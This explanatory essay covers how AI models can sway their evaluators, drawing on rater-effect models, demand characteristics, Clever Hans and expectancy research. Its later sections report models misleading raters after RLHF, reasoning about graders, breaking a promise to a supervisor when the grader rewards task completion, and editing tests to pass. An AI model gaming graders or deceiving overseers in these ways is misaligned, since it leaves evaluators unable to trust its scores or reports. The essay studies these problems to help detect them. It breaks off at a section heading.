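# How a model under evaluation can influence its evaluators, and how to detect it

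## How can the subject of a test change the test?

Developers judge AI models largely by scores, and many of those scores come from people who read a model's answers and rate them. A model's behaviour can change these scores without changing the quality of its answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers judged models at the AI company Anthropic. A crowdworker held a conversation with a language model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. Roughly once a week, the researchers trained a new version of the model on these choices and gave it to the crowdworkers. If one of these workers also scored single replies, and approved of many more after six weeks than at the start, any of three changes could have produced the same weekly approval figures: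 the model may have improved, which was the aim; the worker may have become easier to please; or the model may have picked up a manner that makes wrong answers look right.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes more than a million comparisons, collected in weekly batches for Meta's chat model of the same name. Annotators chose the better of two answers and marked how much better it was. Over the months, they marked more and more pairs as nearly equal. The paper attributes this to the model's improvement, since later versions wrote two good answers where earlier ones had written one. That is plausible, but annotators who had grown tired or used to the task could also have marked more pairs as nearly equal.

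A rater is a person who scores answers or picks the better of two. Developers also use other models, called graders, for this work. "Evaluator" covers both.

Psychologists and medical researchers call the general problem reactivity. French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, cite people who walk more when they wear a step counter, and people who report more anxiety after filling in a questionnaire about the consequences of illness. They think the resulting bias in a clinical trial is often small enough to ignore. This literature is about changes in the subject. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, for example, uses the word only for changes in people's behaviour or performance that occur because someone is measuring them. When people rate AI models, the rater is the measuring instrument and can change too. Reactivity in this wider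 sense is any change that measuring causes, whether in the thing measured or in the measurement.

Developers also train on the scores, so an error in them does not stay in a table of results. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. It usually starts from a model that developers have already tuned on example answers. Raters compare pairs of its answers, and from these comparisons the developers train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. A simple rule ties the numbers to the choices:

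probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = σ(reward of A − reward of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The reward model learns only from the raters' choices, so anything that influenced those choices can also affect the reward.

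Raters repeat this work as a model develops. A reward model quickly loses accuracy on answers unlike those it learned from, so Meta gathered new comparisons for each new version of Llama 2. More recently, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's social chat models went through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, with the preferences of trained annotators as the main reward signal. A rater on such a project can spend months rating successive versions of one model.

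### What goes into a score

Educational testing has a standard way of separating the quality of a piece of work from the habits of the person marking it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI. Their tool, the many-facet Rasch model, looks at the odds that a rater gives an answer one score and not the score just below it:

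log odds = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for that score

Severity is how strictly a rater scores work of a given quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. A model called T5 had the highest raw average of the models. After they corrected for severity, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. Many summaries had only one rater, and the paper presents the result as a proof of concept, but it still shows that a ranking of models can depend on which raters scored them.

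The Rasch model finds severity by comparing raters with one another. Suppose a model writes in a warm, assured tone that wins every rater over to the same degree. No rater stands out, and the effect of the tone goes down as quality. To trace a model's influence one has to pull such effects out and give them terms of their own. With the criterion and the scale held fixed, that gives:

**score = quality shown in the test + effect of presentation + effect of what the rater believes about the source − rater severity + noise**

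Developers see only the sum. If an answer gains half a point between March and May, any of the five terms may have moved.

A subject may perform differently in a test than elsewhere, because performance changes with demand characteristics, the cues from which a subject infers what the researchers are looking for. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and the study found no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes. Still, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that once a model is known to behave differently under test, safety claims must be narrowed to match, whatever the cause of the difference.

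Expectancy effects change the belief term, as when a rater expects a good answer from a famous model and so finds one. Rater drift, the slow change in a rater's standards, changes severity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats drift as something any testing programme has to monitor. Language models used as graders also have a severity. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models label social media comments for hatefulness and found that the models differed systematically from human raters in how readily they labelled a comment hateful.

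A model has the most direct control over its presentation, through length, tone, layout and apparent confidence. Nie and colleagues dropped pairs of answers that differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that their reward model would not learn to favor either. This filter works only for features that someone has thought to count, so it doesn't control for how authoritative an answer sounds.

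*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of human ratings of chatbot conversations, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Collecting more ratings mostly fixes this kind of noise, because independent errors centred on zero cancel out, but it does not remove a shift in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that if prolonged strain pushes many raters' judgements the same way, more labels only make the biased average more precise. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to test and does not show that it happens. The same reasoning applies to any bias that raters share, including one caused by the model.

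The terms that make up a score can't be separated from the score alone, so the remedies all hold some of them constant. Blinding hides which model wrote an answer and is meant to keep the belief term from differing between models. Anchor items are answers of fixed quality that raters score repeatedly. Because their quality and presentation stay constant, a change in severity is visible in their scores.

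### One answer, or every answer after it

A model can raise the score of the answer the rater is judging (immediate influence), and it can change how the rater scores later work (carry-over). *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports effects closely related to both in one experiment.

The participants saw twelve faces for half a second and said whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. After 150 trials alone, each participant did 300 more with an AI system that answered "more sad" about 65% of the time. On each of these trials, the participant answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then switch. Participants switched 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. These rates measure only the AI's immediate effect on judgments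 of the faces on the screen.

The carry-over appeared in participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's verdict on each face. Working alone, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. With the AI, they did so 56.3% of the time on average, rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. Other participants, who worked with human partners instead of the AI, showed no such increase.

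The experiment shows that a few hundred exposures to an AI adviser can change a person's unaided judgement. It does not prove that raters' judgements drift towards those of the models they rate, because nobody was scoring the AI.

Immediate influence inflates the scores of the model that exerts it, and a new rater who sees the same answer is just as exposed to it. Carry-over stays with the rater and affects later scores. If the rater becomes equally generous to all models, comparisons made on the same day are still valid, but comparisons between March and May are not. If the rater instead comes to prefer one model's style, same-day comparisons are also biased in that model's favor.

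### More lenient, or worse at telling

The score equation treats a change in a rater as a change in severity, which raises or lowers all scores alike. Raters can also become worse at telling good answers from bad ones, which a single severity figure can't represent. Signal detection theory calls this ability sensitivity and measures it separately from the criterion, which is how readily a rater says "good".

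Both follow from two proportions: H, the share of correct answers that the rater accepts, and F, the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts. The usual formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive criterion means a strict rater and a negative one a lenient rater. Here is an invented rater, early in a project and some weeks later:

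| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 64% |
| Sensitivity | about 1.10 | about 0.68 |
| Criterion | about −0.29 | about −0.70 |

If half of the answers are correct in each period, the rater's approval rate rises from 60% to 74.5%. On a chart, this looks as if the model is improving, but the share of answers the rater judges correctly has dropped from 70% to about 60%.

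Leniency explains only part of this. A rater who kept the original sensitivity and only lowered the bar until 85% of correct answers passed would have accepted about 48% of the wrong ones. The rater in this invented example accepts 64%, and the difference comes from being worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This loss is harder to correct than leniency. A developer who knows that a rater has become half a point more generous can subtract half a point, but subtracting points can't separate correct answers from wrong ones that the rater now scores the same.

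Sensitivity depends on both the rater and the answers. It falls if the rater becomes careless, but also if the rater stays the same and the wrong answers become harder to spot. Evaluators can distinguish these causes only by having the rater judge the same answers early and late in the evaluation.

### Influence without intention

A model can influence its raters as a deliberate strategy, but it can also do so without any intention, either by accident or because training selected for behavior that influences them.

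The AI in the face experiment shifted people's judgement by accident. It was a small image classifier that had learned from slightly biased human labels. Its training did not depend on how its answers affected people, and it had no way to represent the person at the screen. A chat model could also sway raters by accident, through a brisk and confident style learned from ordinary text.

Selection needs a feedback loop. Suppose a model produces two wrong answers of equal quality, one clumsy and one persuasive, and raters approve the persuasive one more often. RLHF then makes answers like it more common. Over many rounds the persuasive habits accumulate, although neither the developers nor the model intended this. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this outcome with a fairly ordinary training set-up. Evaluators had three minutes to judge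 a model's answer to a question about a long passage. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of the earlier answers and 65.1% of the later ones. They did not know which version they were reading, so the belief term can hardly account for the rise. These figures compare two sets of answers, whereas the invented rater above changed over time. The numbers are similar, which shows that a change in the answers alone can have about as large an effect.

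A deliberate strategy requires more of the model, which has to represent the evaluator in some form, predict how its behaviour will affect the score, and choose the behaviour for that reason. Written reasoning sometimes shows the first of these. In one *SayDo* episode, a model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response, then added "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. But it had also noted that the operator's instruction was explicit, which would have been reason enough to pour, so even this reasoning does not establish why the model acted.

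A better way to tell a strategy from an accidental habit is to change what the model knows about its evaluator and see whether its behaviour changes. A strategy should adapt to the evaluator, while an accidental habit should stay much the same. The test is imperfect because training can also select habits that only certain cues trigger, and a well-tuned one may look just like a strategy.

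## What happens when the subject guesses what the test is looking for?

The term "demand characteristics" comes from Orne, a hypnosis researcher at Harvard Medical School. To test whether hypnosis makes people more obedient, he looked for a task so pointless that people who were not hypnotized would refuse it, but his subjects kept complying. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes one attempt in which each subject received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on every sheet. The experimenter took away the subject's watch, promised to return eventually, and gave up after five and a half hours. In a harsher version, after each sheet subjects picked up a card that told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and begin the next. They continued for hours, and afterwards explained that the task must have been a test of endurance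 or something similar.

In Orne's best-known demonstration, an experimenter asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, and they typically answered "Why?" Others who had first agreed to take part in an experiment typically answered "Where?" Orne worked with three or four people per group and called the work highly informal, so the results illustrate compliance rather than measure it.

Orne thought that subjects want the study to succeed and treat it as a puzzle whose solution is the researcher's hypothesis. This can bias the result in a way that obedience alone would not. The cues that help them solve the puzzle include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can tell that somebody expects a change. Orne thought subjects mostly played the part of the "good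 subject" without being aware of it.

Orne and a colleague also tested the cues without the sensory deprivation. Earlier deprivation studies had reported striking effects, and Orne suspected that the release forms and the panic button caused some of them. So he left people alone for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, without depriving them of anything. One group had a red panic button and the other trappings of a deprivation study. Ten controls had no button and knew they were controls. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, six of them significantly at a lenient 10% threshold.

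Later psychologists added other roles. In 1972 Weber and Cook described four: the good subject tries to confirm the hypothesis, the negative subject tries to spoil it, the faithful subject follows the instructions whatever the study is for, and the apprehensive subject tries to make a good impression. If the hypothesis is that people cheat, a good subject would cheat and an apprehensive one would not. Safety tests of AI models have the same ambiguity, because the researchers may hope to catch bad behaviour while the score rewards good behaviour.

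Demand characteristics change how the subject performs, so the score can be misleading even if the rater is entirely accurate. Blinding the rater does not prevent this.

### How large is the effect in people?

Cues about the hypothesis have a small average effect on how subjects respond. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects from 52 studies that deliberately varied what subjects could learn about the hypothesis. Subjects shifted towards the hypothesis by g = 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), so the average subject who received a cue responded more favourably to the hypothesis than about 58% of those who did not.

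The effect of demand characteristics varies too much between studies for researchers to correct for it by subtracting the average, 0.21, from their results. The meta-analysis gives a predicted range of −0.46 to 0.89 for the effect in a new study. If the true effects are normally distributed with the estimated spread, roughly a quarter of them go in the opposite direction to the hypothesis, so in some studies the cues will have hidden a real effect.

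Two large sets of online experiments found no evidence that participants change their responses to fit what they think the researchers expect. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, told some of their 2,254 participants what the study was meant to show. The participants divided money with a stranger, judged a moral dilemma or went through an exercise meant to change their attitudes to a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants thought the researchers expected, but not how they behaved, judged or felt.

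Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known experimental designs from political science with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, some people read a news article about a white supremacist group's planned rally, and others read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. Telling respondents an experiment's purpose did not, on average, change the results. Offering some of them money to answer as the researchers expected occasionally produced a detectable shift, but there was none when Mummolo and Peterson pooled all the experiments.

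### Why a correct guess often changes nothing

Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, distinguish what subjects believe the hypothesis is, whether they want to go along with it, and how they do so, which Orne's account treats as one. A cue has an effect only if subjects form a belief about the hypothesis, want to act on it, and have a way to do so. Suppose that 60% of subjects guess the hypothesis, and that of these 30% try to help and 10% try to hinder. Helpers then outnumber hinderers by only 12% of the sample, and the helpers still have to know which answer would help.

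The participants in the experiments by Woodley and colleagues knew the hypothesis but apparently had no wish to confirm it. In the political science surveys, payment should have made respondents want to confirm the hypothesis, so the weak response there suggests that they had trouble working out how to do it. A respondent in a survey experiment sees only one version of the material and has to work out what the other group saw before knowing which way to shift their answers. Mummolo and Peterson also point out that an online survey has no experimenter in the room whose tone or expression might give the answer away.

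Orne offered another explanation. He suspected that cues work best when they convey a study's purpose without making it obvious, because a subject who is fully aware of what the researcher wants may bias their responses the other way in an effort to be honest. If he is right, experiments that announce the hypothesis test a weak form of the effect. The meta-analysis has the same limitation because it covers only explicit cues. Subtle cues are harder to study, partly because researchers seldom write them down. Klein and colleagues (2012) examined method sections in two leading psychology journals and usually found very little about anything that could have shaped subjects' guesses.

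The null results are persuasive for anonymous online studies, where subjects have little reason to care about the outcome. They are weak evidence about how a subject will behave when it has strong reasons to care, or when its behaviour has been shaped as if it did.

### A subject that has read the literature

Language models know a great deal about how people test them. This has given rise to the term evaluation awareness, which means a model's recognition that it is being tested or trained. One argument put forward in 2026 holds that such knowledge is enough to produce something very like demand characteristics, with no hidden aim on the model's part. It has five steps:

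1. In pretraining, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Some of that text explains how developers train models, what reward models score and what safety tests look like.
2. The knowledge brings no desire for reward with it, much as learning about dopamine does not make anyone pursue dopamine.
3. In later training, something about a task brings the knowledge into play, and the model's reasoning turns to what the grader is likely to check.
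4. This reasoning earns extra reward wherever the grader's score departs from what the developers wanted, for instance where a confident answer scores better than a correct one.
5. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a high score, so the model reasons about graders more often.

The fourth step matters most. If a grader rewarded exactly what the developers intended, working out its criteria and doing the task well would lead to the same answer, and training would not favour one over the other. There is some evidence that working out the criteria does give an advantage. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which has an internal representation of the grader that researchers can locate. When researchers steered the model away from that representation, its behaviour changed and it earned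 less reward in training.

The most detailed record of the fifth step comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined versions of o3 saved during a long stretch of reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. They gave these versions alignment tests that were not part of the training. The model's written reasoning identified the situation as an alignment test in 2.0% of complete runs through a task early in training, and in 20.6% late in training.

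In a test about falsifying logs, the model reasoned about oversight more and more often, but the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise. The model also did not become significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when asked. It seems to have become more ready to use knowledge it already had, as expected if the argument is right.

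Other results from the same work fit this argument less well. In one test, the model learns that it is in an evaluation and that a score above a threshold will block its deployment. In a second version, a score below the threshold blocks deployment, so the model has no reason to underperform. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version. If mentioning an evaluation were enough to trigger the reasoning, it should have increased in both. A defender of the argument could reply that a penalty for doing well is itself a strong cue, because researchers often build safety tests that way.

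Thinking about the reward also did not reliably lead to behaviour that looks good. In another test, the model fills in a private survey about its future powers and must then give a copy to a safety board. Over training, it considered a growing range of theories about what was being rewarded, yet its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that a model can correctly recognise an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. Corneille and Lush call human subjects who make this kind of mistake "hypothesis-mistaken".

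### Scheming, good guessing or habit

A 2025 study of scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, first reported the rise from 2.0% to 20.6%. A scheming model has its own goals and behaves strategically during training or testing to protect them. If the model is scheming, it thinks about graders because its goals depend on getting past them. Under the demand-characteristics argument, the model need not have such goals, and its reasoning about graders is background knowledge that training happened to reward. The evidence offered for this is that the model's reasoning often stops at the score and mentions no further goal that the score would serve.

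Its proponent suggests three ways to tell good guessing from scheming. The first is to put the model in settings with no hint of evaluation, where a schemer should keep pursuing its goals but a good guesser should stop thinking about graders. The second is to convince the model that nobody is evaluating it and see whether the behaviour disappears. The third is to compare models. If the behaviour comes from good guessing, it should increase with a model's knowledge and reasoning ability, whereas if it comes from scheming, it should increase with the strength of the model's goals.

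None of these tests is easy to carry out. A cautious schemer might also behave normally in a setting with nothing to gain, and there is no agreed measure of how strongly a model pursues goals. The second test depends on the model believing what it is told. One of Orne's subjects complained that "Psychologists always lie!", and the late version of o3 reasoned in much the same way. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) describes a prompt that asks for one kind of number but includes a hint that the grader rewards another. The late version followed the hint more often than the early one did. It sometimes did so even after being told that people would review its reasoning whenever it exploited the hint, reasoning that the warning was a bluff meant to scare it.

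One researcher who studied o3 has concluded that nobody can currently say which account is right for this model. It is hard to tell because schemers and models that simply pursue reward would both think about reward a great deal.

A model may also act from reflex, which takes less thought than either of the other possibilities. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the blogger Nostalgebraist (2026) distinguishes the flexible pursuit of reward from reflexes that reward has instilled. A model that learned to oversell its work because overselling once fooled a grader may keep doing it with a user who has plainly asked it to stop. Nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to their graders in some settings, but thinks much of the bad behaviour people meet in everyday use is reflexive. Evaluators can test for a reflex by changing what the model believes about its grader and checking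 whether the behaviour persists.

### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran such a test. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would not have worked well, because models can recognise this as a trap. In one trial, GPT-5.5 took the contrast between the grader's and the user's preferences as a sign of a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, including memos, news articles and style guides. Each set contained roughly 4,600 documents that described what somebody prefers, but none showed an AI model acting on that preference.

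Their first design gave the model the preferences of one party only, and it failed. A model that learned what the grader wanted would often infer that users or developers wanted the same thing, so a change in its behaviour could have been an attempt to serve them. The final design sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a certain feature and that the developer prefers its opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse:

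gap = rate of the feature when the grader wants it and the developer does not − rate when the developer wants it and the grader does not

The gap is zero if the model ignores both parties, positive if it sides with the grader, and negative if it sides with the developer. Most of the features were coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the version trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. Even so, the result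 means that the absolute size of a gap is less trustworthy than a change in it.

They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same capability training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew as training went on, though the growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any preferences it read about.

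One task tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the job only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

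| What the model had learned about the grader | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second task, about falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. This is a problem for honesty tests, because a model like this would do well on a test that it believed was scoring honesty.

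Training that rewards cheating has a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding problems until they learned to edit the tests they were supposed to pass. On one measure of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the cheating version for one pair, and from 2 to 15 for the other.

Reflexes alone can't explain these results, because the behaviour followed the model's beliefs about the grader. But the results don't distinguish scheming from good guessing. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else. Their experiment supplies some of the evidence that the demand-characteristics argument lacked, by showing that a model can pick up a belief about its grader from ordinary-looking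 documents and act on it. Showing that the behaviour starts with pretraining knowledge would require running the same reinforcement learning on models with and without that knowledge. The evidence for growth over training also comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks.

### How far does the analogy hold?

Orne's subject and a model in training both use cues to work out what a test is for. A human subject's participation usually ends after the test, but a model that guesses correctly gets a higher score, and training strengthens whatever produced the guess before the next task begins.

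Small advantages add up under these conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of training raised the odds of reasoning about the evaluation by 1%. After about 256 rounds, the share of trajectories with such reasoning would rise from 2.0% to 20.6%. The closest human equivalent is the bonus that Mummolo and Peterson offered, but their respondents could not learn through repeated attempts what earned it.

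People who take part in online studies for a living go through thousands of trials, which makes them a useful comparison for a model in training. Their pay depends on whether researchers accept their work as careful, and hardly ever on whether they confirm a hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson cite findings that experimental effects are smaller among experienced participants than among newcomers. If experience turned people into "good subjects", who try to confirm the hypothesis, the effects would be expected to be larger. Experience seems to teach whatever behaviour is rewarded, and a model's training rewards satisfying the grader.

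The small average effect in people is therefore not an upper limit for models. Reinforcement learning can replace the motive to help, which was missing in the online experiments. The skill that survey respondents lacked is also less of an obstacle, since a model can easily switch coding styles. The same logic should apply when the reward comes from people, who may approve of a misleading answer. But Højmark and colleagues tested beliefs about an automated grader, and the effect could be weaker with human raters, who disagree with one another and are harder to predict than a script that runs unit tests.

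The analogy holds up better for finding out what a subject was thinking. Orne warned of a "pact of ignorance" in interviews after an experiment, because subjects know that guessing the hypothesis may disqualify them and the experimenter would prefer not to lose the data. Corneille and Lush describe a study by Nichols and Maner in which subjects learned the hypothesis at the start, but none admitted knowing it at the end. Researchers can read a model's written reasoning, but it may leave things out. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's monitoring of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness that the model never put into words.

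Safety training makes a model's written reasoning even harder to interpret. Between the late version of o3 and the released model, reasoning about reward and oversight in the log falsification test fell from 54.9% of trajectories to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, the same kind of reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model in the first test had learned to act well for good reasons or to stop writing down its other reasons.

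## How do evaluators' expectations change the scores they give?

A teacher who believes that a pupil is gifted may explain more and wait longer for answers, and the pupil may then write a better essay. The same teacher may also give an ordinary essay a higher mark than it deserves. Psychologists call both expectancy effects. In the score equation, favourable treatment raises the quality shown in the test, while generous recording changes only the term for what the rater believes. A second marker who knows nothing about the pupil can correct a generous mark but can't undo the extra teaching, because it made the essay itself better.

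### A horse that watched its questioners

In 1904, a horse in Berlin named Hans appeared to read, count and do sums. He tapped out answers with his right forefoot to problems set by his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, and by other questioners. In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes tracing the answers to the people asking the questions.

Pfungst tested the horse Hans both when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. Asked to tap the number on a card, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the result.

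The answers therefore came from people, and Pfungst still had to find out how the horse got them. He fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had been misleading because Hans strained to see past them, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He was right in 72% of these doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see the questioner, which would put his success rate in such trials at about 53%.

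Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After posing a problem, questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioners jerked their heads up very slightly, and Hans stopped. They did this involuntarily. People who watched Pfungst work with the horse without knowing what to look for never noticed his movements.

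Sceptics suggested that the questioner's head might be following the horse's foot. Two observers with stopwatches timed them, one watching the head and the other the foot. For Pfungst and one other questioner, the head nearly always moved first. The timings were much less clear for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Pfungst settled the question by giving the cues on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the 20th tap, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until the 14th tap, Hans tapped 14.

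Hans did tap the right numbers, and the onlookers counted them correctly. More accurate scoring would not have exposed the error, because the questioners' expectations had already shaped the performance. Handlers of detection dogs still face this problem. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* (Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues, 2020) lists handler-induced false alerts among the commonly reported errors in search tests.

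### Rats and schoolchildren

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal studied the effects of expectations by assigning them to people at random. In an experiment published with Kermit Fode in 1963, he gave 12 psychology students five rats each and asked them to teach the rats to run a maze. He told six students that their rats came from a line bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that theirs came from a line bred to be poor at them. All the rats were of the same strain, but those described as good at mazes learned significantly better. A second experiment, in which rats learned tasks in a Skinner box (a chamber that rewards an animal for a chosen action), gave a similar result.

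Rosenthal concluded that the students had unintentionally treated the two sets of rats differently. Neither experiment showed signs of falsified data. But the students who held the expectations also kept the records, so the maze experiment can't fully distinguish better learning by the rats from biased recording by the students. It was also small, with only six students in each group.

In what became known as the Pygmalion study, Rosenthal and Jacobson tested whether teachers' expectations could make children learn faster, as students' expectations had done with rats. The study began in 1964 at a California elementary school. All the children took an intelligence test, and the researchers told teachers that it could predict "intellectual blooming". The researchers then picked about a fifth of the children in each of 18 classes at random and told the teachers that these children would make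 unusual progress. When the children retook the test eight months later, the named children had gained just over 12 IQ points on average, and the others just over 8.

A difference of four points is about a quarter of a standard deviation on the usual IQ scale. It was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the youngest children accounted for much of it, and the advantage shrank steadily from the first grade to the sixth. Critics, including the educational psychologist Robert Thorndike, objected that the test was unsuitable for the youngest children, some of whom had implausibly low initial scores. The objection is serious because the effect was largest in the grades where the measurement was weakest.

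Later experiments found a smaller effect on intelligence. Raudenbush (1984) cites a review by Smith that put the average effect of teachers' expectations at 0.16 standard deviations for IQ, across 22 estimates, and at 0.38 for school achievement, across 78. The difference makes sense, because teachers have more control over how much arithmetic a child learns than over the child's score on a reasoning test. An analysis of 18 randomised experiments found that the effect on IQ was weaker when teachers already knew the children, probably because a teacher who has formed an opinion over several weeks gives less weight to a researcher's announcement.

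Other studies have found that when teachers expect more of pupils, they tend to teach them more material (a correlation of 0.26), treat them more warmly (0.20) and give them more chances to respond (0.19). Teaching more material and treating pupils warmly also have the strongest links to how well pupils then do. An expectation can thus change performance through ordinary help, without a secret signal like the one Hans used.

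### What 345 studies add up to

Rosenthal and Rubin's 1978 review, *Interpersonal expectancy effects*, covered 345 studies in eight areas. For each area, the table gives the share of results that were significant in the predicted direction and the average effect as d, the difference between high-expectation and low-expectation groups in standard deviations.

| Area | Average effect (d) | Significant results |
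|---|---|---|
| Laboratory interviews | 0.14 | 38% |
| Reaction time | 0.17 | 22% |
| Learning and ability | 0.54 | 29% |
| Judging people, for example from photographs | 0.55 | 27% |
| Inkblot tests | 0.84 | 44% |
| Everyday situations | 0.88 | 40% |
| Judging physical stimuli, such as tones | 1.05 | 43% |
| Animal learning | 1.73 | 73% |

Chance alone would produce significant results in about 5% of studies, so the review is strong evidence that expectations sometimes matter. Rosenthal and Rubin calculated that it would take more than 65,000 unpublished studies with null results to cancel the overall finding. That figure is evidence that an effect exists, not that it is large. The median effect size across the eight areas was 0.70. Doctoral dissertations, which are more likely to remain available when they find no effect, had a median of only 0.38, compared with 0.82 for all other studies.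 This gap suggests that selective publication inflated the averages considerably.

Some of the studies had controls against cheating and recording errors, and their median effect was 0.48. This median and the 0.70 come from different sets of studies, so the difference between them does not measure how much of the effect came from biased records. Still, a median effect of 0.48 with these controls is good evidence that expectations often change the performance itself.

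Some of the early demonstrations have held up less well than the general claim. Before the rat experiments, Rosenthal and Fode had students show people photographs of strangers and collect ratings of how successful the strangers looked. Students who expected high ratings got higher ones. Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, had three groups of experimenters repeat the task with different information about the expected result, and found no expectancy effect.

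Pfungst's account of Hans is the most secure finding in this literature, because he could switch the horse's behaviour on and off at will. Teachers' expectations also appear to have a real effect, but it is modest for achievement and small for IQ. The effect of an evaluator's expectations in a new setting depends on how much room the evaluator has to help, hint or interpret, so an average of 0.70 is not a safe guide to it.

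### The same model under a better name

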